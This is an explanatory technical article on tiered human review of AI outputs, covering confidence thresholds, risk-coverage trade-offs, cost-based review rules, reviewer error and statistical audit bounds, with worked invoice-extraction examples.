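# Tiered Human Review of AI Outputs: Verification Effort and Residual Error

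## What tiered review of AI outputs is

Tiered review is a way of checking an AI system's work when there is too much of it for people to check in full. Software scores each output by how likely it is to be wrong, or by how much harm an error would do, and the score determines how closely a person checks it. Some outputs are released with no human check, some get a brief look, and the rest get a full check. Banks and insurers use the method on data that AI extracts from documents, and hospitals have tried it on breast scans. The aim is to reduce the time people spend on review without letting more errors into the final output.

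The problem has become pressing because AI output is growing faster than the time people have to check it. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result stays tied to scarce experts and slow feedback, so firms come under pressure to release work unverified. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for how much gets checked. If machines can do a share *m* of the checking, and people have time for a fraction *c* of what remains, the share of outputs checked is *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*. With *m* at 0.2 and *c* at 0.5, that is 60%. If output doubles and the staff stays the same, the share falls to 40%. These are models, not measurements, but software companies such as Meta and Anthropic, where AI writes a growing share of the code, already face the problem they describe. *Beyond Code Generation*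 (2026) predicts that firms will respond by automating the checks on low-risk changes and saving human reviewers for high-risk ones.

### One field on an invoice

The method is easiest to see in reading data from documents. An AI model takes a scanned invoice a company has received and returns its contents as separate fields, such as supplier, date and amount due. Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action*, explains Microsoft's document-reading service using the example of an invoice total of $14,228.02. The software returns the value, its location on the page, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 that estimates how reliable that value is.

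A confidence score is one kind of *quality signal*, which is any score or flag available before review that is meant to predict whether an output is wrong or harmful. Box, a cloud storage company, computes its confidence score by requesting several responses from a language model and measuring how well they agree. Microsoft trains a separate model to produce the score because, as Filcik notes, language models are notoriously overconfident about their own answers.

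The software then compares the score with one or more *thresholds*. A threshold is the value of a quality signal at which an output moves from one *review tier* to another. Review tiers are levels of human checking that differ in how much effort they take and how likely they are to catch an error. Box suggests thresholds of 0.90 and 0.70, which make three tiers. If the invoice total scores 0.95, it falls in the *auto-accept tier*, where outputs are released without human review, and the payment can go ahead. At 0.80 it gets a *quick check*, in which a clerk glances at the highlighted figure on the scan and confirms it. At 0.55 it gets a *full review*, which takes more effort and is more thorough. The clerk checks the value against the source document, at the standard the company used before it had tiers.

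Box presents its numbers as a starting point. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) advises customers to set a separate threshold for each field, because scores for dates and amounts may be distributed quite differently. It also advises them to recalibrate the thresholds whenever they switch models. For yes-or-no decisions, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Murić and Minton, 2026) describes systems with two thresholds. These systems automatically accept cases above the upper threshold, automatically reject cases below the lower one, and send those in between to people.

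A threshold of 0.90 is of little use unless the model's confidence scores match its actual accuracy, so that outputs scored 90% are right 90% of the time. This match is called *calibration*. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model to read articles on clinical trials and classify whether an outcome had gone up, gone down or shown no significant difference. The 966 answers with scores above 0.93 had an average score of 98.4%, close to the 97.4% that were right. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), the document model's scores were much too low, averaging 0.781 although nearly all its extractions were correct. Under Box's thresholds, a field with that average score would get a quick check it almost certainly did not need. Overconfident scores have the opposite effect, releasing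 errors without review.

For routing, the signal has to be well calibrated and also rank wrong outputs below right ones. If 92.5% of a system's outputs are right and every output scores 0.925, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the right outputs from the wrong ones.

### Likelihood of error and harm if wrong

The same confidence score can justify different treatment because equally likely errors can cause different amounts of harm. Box advises that a confidence of 0.70 may be enough for tagging documents in a content library, but not for financial data from an invoice. Errors within one invoice also differ in harm. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, contrasts a misread letter in a paragraph of text with a misread amount that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. A standard character error rate gives these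 errors similar weight.

Deployed systems route outputs for review based on the likelihood of error, the harm an error would do, or both. Box's three bands use likelihood alone. A rule that every payment above $10,000 needs full review uses harm alone, and it would move the $14,228.02 total out of the auto-accept tier whatever its score. To combine the two, an organisation can multiply the chance of an error by its cost. A 2% chance of a mistake that costs $5,000 is an expected loss of $100, while a 30% chance of a wrong tag that costs a dollar to fix is an expected loss of 30 cents, so the first output deserves review more, even though it is more reliable. The theory of threshold-setting builds on this calculation. In finance, a wrong approval does much more harm than an unnecessary review. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore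 bank OCBC, treats a wrongly approved value as a financial or compliance error and an unnecessary review as a small loss of efficiency.

### How errors reach the final output

Suppose that an AI system extracts 1,000 invoice totals and gets 75 of them wrong. (The figures in this example are invented.) The thresholds put 750 totals in the auto-accept tier, 150 in the quick check and 100 in full review. A wrong total can reach the final output in four ways:

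1. The system auto-accepted it. Of the 750 totals in this tier, 15 are wrong, and all 15 go through.
2. A reviewer missed it in a quick check. Of the 150 totals, 25 are wrong. Reviewers find 15 of those and miss 10.
3. A reviewer missed it in full review. Of the 100 totals, 35 are wrong. Reviewers find 28 and miss 7.
4. A reviewer introduced it. Reviewers see 190 correct totals across the two tiers and change 2 of them to something wrong.

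That makes 34 wrong totals, a *residual error* of 3.4%. Residual error is the share of final outputs, across all tiers, that are still wrong after review. The *catch rate* is the share of errors in a tier that its reviewers find and correct. Here it is 60% in the quick check and 80% in full review. *Prevalence* is the share of the outputs a reviewer sees that contain an error. It is 35% in full review here, but would be 7.5% if the same reviewers saw every output. Triage therefore changes both how many outputs they review and how often those outputs contain errors.

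Tiered review reduces *verification effort*, the human time spent checking and correcting outputs. If a quick check takes 30 seconds and a full review takes three minutes, tiered review takes about six hours, compared with 50 hours for full review of all 1,000 totals.

The last route is easy to overlook because a human check seems as if it can only help. Lonkar recommends that organisations separately record the errors reviewers correct, the errors they accept and the correct values they change, and that they not treat a reviewer's presence alone as evidence of safety.

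Errors in the auto-accept tier are harder to count because nobody looks at them. An organisation can estimate them by having people check a random sample of auto-accepted outputs, called an *audit sample*. Banks already do some of this through mandatory sample checks that include automatically approved items, as Jin and colleagues describe. An audit can also correct a misleading automatic measure. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) set a 10% limit on the error rate among accepted fields from shop receipts. Automatic comparison with reference answers put the rate at 9.6%. Three people who checked accepted fields without seeing the automatic verdicts found a rate of 1.3%. Their figure was lower because the automatic comparison had marked correct values as wrong.

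### The risk-coverage curve

*Coverage* is the share of outputs that is auto-accepted, 75% in the example. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if the signal helps distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, lowers the error rate among accepted outputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) define it with two functions. The function *f* produces the answer, and *g* is 1 if the system accepts that answer and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of *g* over all inputs. Risk is the average loss over the accepted inputs, which is their error rate when every mistake counts the same.

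To draw the curve, sort the outputs by score from highest to lowest, accept more and more of them, and work out the error rate at each step. For the 1,000 invoice totals it might run like this:

| Lowest score accepted | Totals accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 250 | 25% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.97 | 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 750 | 75% | 15 | 2.0% |
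| 0.70 | 900 | 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 0 (accept everything) | 1,000 | 100% | 75 | 7.5% |

The last 100 totals contain 35 of the 75 errors, so reviewing that tenth of the work covers nearly half the errors. If the signal did not predict errors, the error rate would be around 7.5% in every row, and reviewing the lowest scores would be no better than reviewing at random.

Li's trial-reading model has a curve of about this shape. Its error was 7.3% over all 1,218 test answers and 2.6% over the most confident 80%. The most confident 35%, about 427 answers, contained no errors, though that does not make the true rate zero. Jin and colleagues got a much worse curve on real invoices. Their two AI models got only 52% and 54% of the fields right. Using both models and a purpose-built confidence score, they could auto-accept 28% of fields with the error held to 5%, 49% at 10%, and 67% at 20%. Even the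 strictest limit allows one wrong value in twenty, which is a lot for a bank that regards each one as a critical error.

Industry has its own names for these quantities. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) lists the straight-through processing rate, which corresponds to coverage, along with the manual review rate and the false auto-approval rate. A common goal, as Gurram states it, is to accept as many fields as possible while keeping the error among accepted fields under a fixed cap. A system can meet that goal and still have a high residual error, because the cap does not cover errors that reviewers miss or introduce.

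### Compared with what

Whether the invoice workflow "keeps quality" depends on what it replaced. Its residual error is 3.4%, less than half the 7.5% of totals that would be wrong with no review. If one person fully reviewed everything, with the same 80% catch rate and the same tendency to make about one correct total in a hundred wrong, they would miss 15 errors per thousand totals and introduce about 9, for a residual error of 2.4%. The tiered workflow therefore leaves ten more wrong totals per thousand than full review by one person. Double review, in which two people work separately and then settle their differences, would be an even stricter comparison, but it would take at least twice the labour.

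Human review is far from perfect in practice. In systematic reviews of medical research, people copy results out of published trials. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites one estimate that puts the error rate for a single person at about 30%, counting any small discrepancy from the reference. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites evidence that double extraction, in which a second person also extracts the data, reduces errors only slightly. An AI workflow could match single review in such a field and still leave many errors.

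Industry claims often leave the baseline vague. Filcik reports that a large insurer cut its human review burden by nearly 50% with Microsoft's confidence scores, "compared to previous solutions". It is unclear how thorough those solutions were, and the reduction in review work does not measure how many errors remained in the final records.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can identify the best thresholds for given costs and catch rates, but its results are only as good as those inputs. Benchmark tests such as Li's run a quality signal on outputs with known answers. They measure error in the auto-accept tier well, at least for that kind of document, but usually involve no reviewers. Simulations can model reviewers. Murić and Minton's simulation can show how the workload responds to the thresholds, but it assumes perfect reviewers and perfectly calibrated scores, which rules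 out three of the four routes to residual error. Experiments with real reviewers measure catch rates directly, though people may behave differently when they know they are in a study. Randomised clinical trials come closest to a complete answer because they can compare triage with ordinary practice on similar patients and count both the work and the missed disease. Records of deployed systems cover far more outputs than any experiment, under real deadlines, but they seldom include a comparison group and omit errors that nobody looked for.

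## The theory of where to set review thresholds

Checking an output is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent, by stopping the release of a wrong output, is greater than the value of the time it takes. Two rules from the twentieth century apply this reasoning to cases with only one kind of check, which never misses an error. Tiered review needs a fuller version because it offers several kinds of check and reviewers make mistakes.

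### Chow's rule and Deming's rule

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) deals with pattern recognition, in which a machine assigns an input, such as a scanned letter, to a class. The machine may also reject an input, giving no answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states Chow's rule in general form, which is to reject an input when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. In tiered review, rejecting an output means sending it to a person, and the loss is that person's time. If a check takes 2 minutes and an error takes 100 minutes to fix, a person should check every output with more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

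*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a yes-or-no case where the penalty for rejecting is 0.2 times the penalty for a wrong answer. Chow's rule then sets thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 on the probability of a yes, and the machine rejects only cases that fall between them. A probability of 0.96 leads to the same decision as 0.88. The scores therefore have to be accurate near the thresholds, but errors elsewhere don't affect the decision unless they move a case across a threshold.

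Chow also showed that extra review has diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that when errors are graphed against rejections, the slope of the curve equals the threshold. This is because the next outputs to go to review are those right at the threshold. Reviewing another hundred outputs therefore prevents about 20 errors when the threshold is 20%, but only about two when it is 2%.

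The statistician W. Edwards Deming arrived at a similar rule for factory inspection in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells his example of a company that put integrated circuits into televisions. Testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad one cost $30, so testing paid only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested every circuit, wasting about $0.30 on each, or nearly $18 per television. In a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best to check everything.

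Deming's rule is all or none because the inspector cannot tell one circuit from another before testing. A quality signal sorts outputs into groups with different error rates. The rule then applies to each group separately, so the best policy can be to check all of one group and none of another.

Some of Deming's assumptions fit AI outputs badly. He assumed that the factory tests the finished product and so finds every bad circuit before the television leaves. But a wrong invoice total may never be noticed, in which case the cost assigned to it has to reflect the harm it does. He also required the supplier's defect rate to be stable, whereas an AI system's error rate can shift with a model update or a new document layout. He wanted factories to keep inspecting samples even under a policy of no inspection.

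### From one check to three tiers

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong and *L* the loss from an error that reaches the final output. A review tier has a cost *c* per output and a catch rate *d*. It is convenient to measure *L* and *c* in minutes of work. An output sent to that tier has an expected cost of

*c* + *L* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

The first term is the reviewer's time, and the second is the loss from errors the reviewer misses. Auto-accepting an output takes no time and catches no errors, so the total is *Lp*. The quick check has values *c*₁ and *d*₁, and full review, which takes more time and catches more errors, has values *c*₂ and *d*₂.

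A quick check prevents an expected loss of *Lpd*₁ and costs *c*₁. It therefore beats auto-accepting when

*p* > *c*₁ / (*L* × *d*₁)

Moving an output from the quick check to full review adds *c*₂ − *c*₁ minutes and raises the catch rate by *d*₂ − *d*₁. Full review beats the quick check when

*p* > (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*L* × (*d*₂ − *d*₁))

With one check and a perfect catch rate, the first formula reduces to *c*/*L*, which is the ratio in Chow's and Deming's rules.

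The quick check has a range of its own only if the first threshold is lower than the second. Multiplying out the fractions reduces this condition to *c*₁/*d*₁ < *c*₂/*d*₂, which means the quick check must cost less per unit of catch rate than full review. Suppose a quick check takes 1 minute and catches 60% of errors, while full review takes 5 minutes and catches 90%. The ratios are 1.7 and 5.6, so the middle tier is useful. If the quick check caught only 15% of errors, its ratio would be 6.7. The organisation should then drop it and use a single threshold at *c*₂/(*L* × *d*₂), even though a quick check would take a fifth of the time.

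These formulas leave out the time it takes to correct an error a reviewer has found. If a correction takes *r* minutes, catching an error saves only *L* − *r*, which replaces *L* in the thresholds, so less review is worthwhile when corrections are slow.

### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

In an example batch of 1,000 outputs, 700 have a 1% chance of error, 200 have a 10% chance and 100 have a 40% chance, for an average of 67 errors. With the same two checks as before and a loss of 50 minutes for each residual error, the thresholds are 3.3% and 26.7%. The 700 safest outputs therefore go unreviewed, the next 200 get a quick check and the remaining 100 get full review.

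Reviewers spend 200 minutes on quick checks and 500 on full reviews, for a total of 700. Nineteen errors remain: 7 in the auto-accepted outputs, 8 of the 20 in the quick-checked outputs, and 4 of the 40 in the fully reviewed outputs. Fully reviewing every output would take 5,000 minutes and leave 6.7 errors.

Now let each residual error cost 1,000 minutes. The thresholds fall to 0.0017 and 0.013. The 700 safest outputs now get a quick check and the other 300 get full review, which takes 2,200 minutes and leaves 8.8 errors. Total cost is review time plus the loss from residual errors:

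| Policy | Review minutes | Errors left | Total cost if an error costs 50 minutes | Total cost if an error costs 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 67 | 3,350 | 67,000 |
| Tiers set for a 50-minute loss | 700 | 19 | 1,650 | 19,700 |
| Tiers set for a 1,000-minute loss | 2,200 | 8.8 | 2,640 | 11,000 |
| Full review of everything | 5,000 | 6.7 | 5,335 | 11,700 |

In both cases, the tiers that minimise total cost leave more errors than full review does, and with a 50-minute loss they leave nearly three times as many. A threshold can therefore be optimal and still lower quality. An organisation that must match the quality of full review needs to make that a separate requirement.

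The estimate of the time lost to an error does not have to be exact, because any loss between about 33 and 133 minutes puts these three groups in the same tiers. But it matters whose loss the organisation counts. If an error takes 50 minutes from the company and another 950 from its customers, a company that counts only its own loss will choose the 700-minute policy. The company and its customers then spend or lose a total of 19,700 minutes, when the total could have been 11,000.

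People who disagree about how much time preventing an error is worth can calculate the value at which the decision changes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this the break-even defect cost, calculated by dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors. The 700-minute policy saves 4,300 minutes compared with full review and leaves 12.3 more errors, so it is better than full review only if preventing an error is worth less than about 350 minutes. The 2,200-minute policy has a break-even of 1,333 minutes. Above that, even the safest group should get full review.

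### Reviewers who miss errors and reviewers who add them

*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a platform that uses AI agents to collect facts about published battery tests, such as a battery's chemistry and capacity. Experts review the facts with low confidence scores. For a given threshold, the paper calculates residual error as coverage multiplied by the error rate among accepted outputs. This formula is common, but it omits most of the errors in this example.

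For the tiers set for a 50-minute loss, coverage is 70% and the error rate among accepted outputs is 1%. The formula therefore gives a residual error of 0.7%, or 7 errors in 1,000 outputs, but the true figure is 19. With the tiers set for a 1,000-minute loss, nothing is auto-accepted and the formula gives zero, though 8.8 errors remain. The formula counts only errors in the auto-accept tier because Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that reviewers are always right. Without that assumption, residual error is the sum over all tiers of each tier's share of the outputs × its error rate × (1 − its catch rate). The catch rates have to be measured on real reviewers.

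Reviewers can also turn a correct output into a wrong one. Let *b* be the probability that they do so. The expected cost of a tier becomes

*c* + *L* × [*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

and a check beats auto-accepting when

*p* > (*c*/*L* + *b*) / (*d* + *b*)

Even if checking took no time, it would reduce errors only where *p* is above *b*/(*d* + *b*), because below that point reviewers add more errors than they remove.

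Suppose that reviewers in the example spoil 1% of the correct outputs they see, at either level of checking. Full review of the 700 safest outputs would remove 6.3 of their 7 errors but introduce 6.9 new ones, so reviewing that group isn't justified, however serious an error is. Full review of all 1,000 outputs would take 5,000 minutes and leave 16 errors. Auto-accepting the 700 and fully reviewing the other 300 would take 1,500 minutes and leave slightly fewer errors, 15.4. Triage could therefore match or beat full review on quality while taking less time, but only if reviewers do net harm on the safest outputs or catch more errors when they have fewer outputs to check, neither of which can happen in a model with perfect reviewers.

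### Choosing how long to look

In Lijo's model, the reviewer decides how long to look for an error instead of choosing between two fixed levels of effort. The time it takes to find an error varies at random around an average of *k* minutes. The chance of finding one within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above *k*/(*L* − *r*), and the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate.

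With *k* at 5 minutes, corrections at 10 minutes and a loss of 600 minutes, the break-even error rate is 0.85%. If the AI gets 20% of outputs wrong, the reviewer should spend about 16 minutes on each, and if it gets 2% wrong, about 4 minutes. In both cases, 0.85% of the final outputs are wrong. A better AI reduces the time spent checking, but the final error rate stays at 0.85% until the AI's own error rate falls below that. The exact result depends on the shape of the detection curve, but the underlying effect is more general. People who trust an AI more check it less, which offsets some of the gain in accuracy.

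In the model, underestimating the AI's error rate can add more to the total loss than overestimating it. If the error rate is above 8.5%, ten times the break-even rate, a reviewer who underestimates it tenfold spends about 12 fewer minutes on each output. Ten times as many errors get through, and the total loss per output rises by 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds only about 7 minutes. An organisation that doubts its confidence scores should therefore lean towards more review.

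Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, 96% of the model's reviews checked either nothing or everything, which is close to Deming's all-or-none rule. The model switched from checking nothing to checking everything between error rates of 2% and 5%. In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error but the instructions said 3% did. Errors remained in 22.5% of the final briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment covers only one model, which was told how much time to assign to lookups and missed errors, and people may behave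 differently.

### Fixed limits and fixed budgets

Some organisations cannot put a price on an error but can set a limit, such as at most 1% wrong among accepted outputs. Others know only how much they can review. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy in both cases is the same kind of rule as Chow's, which accepts outputs whose expected loss is below a threshold. Only the threshold changes with the aim, which may be to minimise cost, to accept as many outputs as possible under an error limit, or to minimise error at a required coverage (the share of outputs accepted).

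The aims place different demands on the quality signal. To set a threshold from costs, an organisation needs calibrated probabilities. To fill a fixed review capacity, it needs only a correct ranking, because reviewers can work down the list until their time runs out. To keep errors below a limit, it needs a ranking and a set of checked outputs from which to find the threshold. If that set is small, the true error rate remains uncertain.

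An organisation with several review tiers also has to divide a fixed budget between quick and thorough checks. Suppose the organisation in the example has 700 minutes. If it spends all of them on full reviews, it can cover the 100 riskiest outputs and 40 of the next group, which leaves 27.4 errors. Giving the 100 riskiest full review and the next 200 a quick check takes the same time but leaves 19 errors, because the 200 quick checks catch 12 errors and the 40 full reviews they replace would have caught only 3.6.

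Murić and Minton work out which yes-or-no decisions to review under a fixed budget. When a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, the value of a perfect review is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the current probability that the answer is yes. Reviewers should therefore take the cases with *p* nearest to 50%. When the aim is instead a high F1 score, which combines the share of yes answers that are right with the share of true yes cases found, the best cut-off for answering yes is at or below 50%, and the range of cases to review moves with it.

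A less likely error can be more worth reviewing because it would do more harm, like the $5,000 mistake compared earlier with a wrong tag, or because it is easier to fix. In the tier formula, review prevents a loss of *L* × *p* × *d*, and both *L* and *d* can vary between outputs. For example, one answer might have a 90% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer could correct the error only one time in ten. Another might have a 40% chance of being wrong, but a reviewer could almost always fix it from a table. If the stakes and checking times are the same, reviewing the second answer prevents over four times as much loss.

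In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply this idea by ranking answers by their risk of being wrong, multiplied by how fixable the likely error is and how much harm it would do, then divided by the cost of review. They tested the ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which they had made wrong in controlled ways. When 20% of the answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. The lowest possible figure was 60%, so almost every answer that either method selected was wrong. But the risk ranking selected about 43 errors that could be fixed from the available evidence, while the review-value ranking selected about 102. As a result, 88.1% of wrong answers were left unrepaired under the risk ranking, compared with 71.6% under the review-value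 ranking.

The gain came largely from choosing errors that were easy to repair. In one run, the review-value ranking selected nearly all the wrong numbers and none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, the share left unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%. Their measure also omits the benefit of withholding a wrong answer that nobody can fix, which reviewers in many workflows can do, perhaps easily. The test involved no human reviewers and used fixed rules to decide which errors were repairable. Park and colleagues also set the fixability rating for each type of error by hand, and raising every rating by 0.2 erased the ranking's advantage. The results support the principle that risk and review value differ, but they do not show that this ranking would give real reviewers a better queue.

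### When valid results are rare

In some work, nearly every output is wrong and the few right ones are very valuable. For example, an AI system may produce hundreds of attempted proofs of an open mathematical problem, only a handful of them valid. An expert has to confirm any proof before it is accepted, so the software can save experts time only by discarding attempts, and the worst mistake is to discard a valid one.

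Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, set the threshold accordingly. They cap the share of valid solutions that the software may reject, for example at 5%, and within that cap reject as many invalid solutions as possible. If *v* is the share of solutions that are valid, *t* the share of invalid ones rejected and *f* the share of valid ones rejected, the number of human reviews for each valid solution found is

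1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *t*) / (*v*(1 − *f*))

If 2% of solutions are valid and the software rejects nothing, experts review 50 solutions for each valid one. If it rejects 80% of the invalid solutions and 5% of the valid ones, they review about 11. Accuracy would be a poor measure of the software, since rejecting every solution would be 98% accurate but would leave the experts no valid solutions to review.

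Nie and colleagues split the checking between two AI models to reject more invalid solutions under the same cap. The first searches the whole solution and its parts for possible errors, and the second judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. With the cap at 5%, experts would have to review 46% fewer invalid solutions on average than if a model voted repeatedly on the whole solution. Training the second model raised the reduction to 57%. They measured the cap on benchmark problems with known answers. On a new problem, the organisation would have to estimate the threshold from a sample, and it would have few examples to estimate from when valid solutions are rare.

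### When checking costs as much as redoing

All of these rules are less useful when checking an output takes nearly as long as producing it by hand. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports both times for OpenAI's test of the same name, in which experts compare AI models' work with a human professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, out of 1,320, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and an expert took 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt.

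The paper models a professional who asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the review time, *H* the time to do the task by hand, and *w* the share of drafts that are good enough. The paper counts a draft as good enough if the expert preferred it to the human's work. The AI saves time only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o's drafts won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have made professionals slower than working alone. GPT-5's drafts won 39% of the time, and the calculated speedup was 1.12 times. Without review or redoing, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person.

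These models date from 2025, and newer ones produce more usable drafts, but review time still limits how much faster the work can go. Lijo points out that if an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft, the work could go at most 3.56 times as fast, even if every draft were good enough. If review took the full 404 minutes, even a perfect model would save no time.

Slow review adds an option to triage, which is to discard a doubtful draft unread. Reviewing an existing draft takes *R* + *pH* minutes on average, where *p* is the probability that it is not good enough, and starting again by hand takes *H*. Review is therefore better only when *p* is below 1 − *R*/*H*, or 73% with GDPval's figures. The organisation should still release the draft unreviewed when *p* is below a second, lower threshold. That threshold would be 18% if a bad draft that got through did harm equivalent to 1,000 minutes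 of work, and neither reviewers nor people working by hand made mistakes. As review time rises, the two thresholds move towards each other until no draft is worth reviewing.

Like BatteryLake's formula, the time model assumes that the reviewer always recognises a bad draft. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. Using the same *L* for every error would hide those cases, so an organisation that can recognise high-stakes tasks in advance should give them a higher *L* and a lower threshold for review.

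## Statistical limits on error in outputs nobody reviews

An audit sample gives an upper limit on the error rate of the auto-accept tier at the current threshold. An organisation can also choose the threshold by running a statistical test on outputs whose correct answers it already knows.

### What a clean audit sample proves

Suppose reviewers check *n* auto-accepted outputs, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

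1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When reviewers check *n* outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is close to 3/*n*. After 100 clean checks, the error rate could still be almost 3%. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean checks, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. When the web-hosting company Vercel counted no reverts among 671 code changes merged without human review, the true revert rate could have been as high as 0.45%.

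Even a good tier often fails this kind of audit. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 contains no errors only 22% of the time. A plan that allows one error needs 473 checks to show a rate below 1%, and a plan that allows two needs 628. The organisation has to pick its plan in advance, because starting with 299 checks and extending the sample whenever an error turns up raises its chance of passing a bad tier above 5%.

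In the earlier example of 1,000 invoice totals, tiered review cut the work from 50 hours to about six. Auditing 299 of the 750 auto-accepted totals, at three minutes each, would add 15 hours. (For a single closed batch of that size, 234 checks would do, because the sample covers so much of the batch.) The number of checks hardly depends on volume, so the audit takes a much smaller share of the saving at a company with more invoices:

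| Outputs auto-accepted between audits | Share of the tier's time saving spent to show error below 1% | Share spent to show error below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 40% | 100% |
| 7,500 | 4% | 40% |
| 75,000 | 0.4% | 4% |

Audits also go out of date, as the drift in the US government's automatic injury coder illustrates. If a company changes models every few months, the results of each audit apply to fewer outputs.

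The arithmetic assumes that the auditors are right. If they notice only 80% of errors, showing a rate below 1% takes 373 clean checks instead of 299. An AI auditor saves human time but needs many more cases. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) reports how many test sessions it takes to bring an upper bound on the chance of unknown failures down to 10%. With perfect labels, it took 3,045 sessions. With GPT-5.6 Luna labelling the sessions and a partial audit of its labels, it took 6,291 or 8,943, depending on the statistical method. The method that took 8,943 sessions saved about 70% of the verified labels.

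### Testing thresholds before using them

The obvious way to choose a threshold, which is to lower it until the observed error on outputs with known answers reaches the target, often misses that target on new outputs. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this method on AI judges, language models that pick the better of two texts in place of a person. They aimed for 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators. They tuned GPT-4's threshold on 500 labelled pairs of summaries and tried it on new pairs, using 1,000 random splits of the data. The tuned threshold met the target in 47.5% of the splits.

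Tuning favours thresholds that did well in the sample by chance. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) shows that the risk of missing the target grows with the number of thresholds tried. The same caution applies to the 427 most confident answers from Li's trial-reading model, which contained no errors. The formula for a sample with no errors would put the error rate for answers this confident below 0.7%, but only if Li had fixed the cut-off before seeing where the errors were.

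Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. A simple version works as follows:

1. Before looking at the labelled data, choose an error limit, a confidence level and a list of thresholds.
2. For each threshold, suppose that the true error among accepted outputs is above the limit, and calculate the chance of seeing as few errors as the labelled data contain. At 95% confidence, the threshold passes if this chance is at most 5%.
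3. Start with the strictest threshold, move to looser ones, and stop at the first failure.
4. Use the loosest threshold that passed.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order keeps the risk of choosing a bad one to at most 5%, however long the list is. The organisation can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

For example, the 1,000 invoice totals can serve as labelled data. A threshold passes if the 95% upper bound on its error rate is at or below the limit.

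| Lowest score accepted | Wrong among accepted | Observed error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 of 250 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.97 | 5 of 500 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.90 | 15 of 750 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.70 | 40 of 900 | 4.4% | 5.7% |

With a limit of 5%, tuning to the observed error would set the threshold at 0.70. But 0.70 fails the test, so the threshold stays at 0.90 and coverage is 75% instead of 90%. With ten times as many labelled totals and the same observed rates, the upper bound at 0.70 would be 4.8%, so 0.70 would pass and coverage would rise to 90%.

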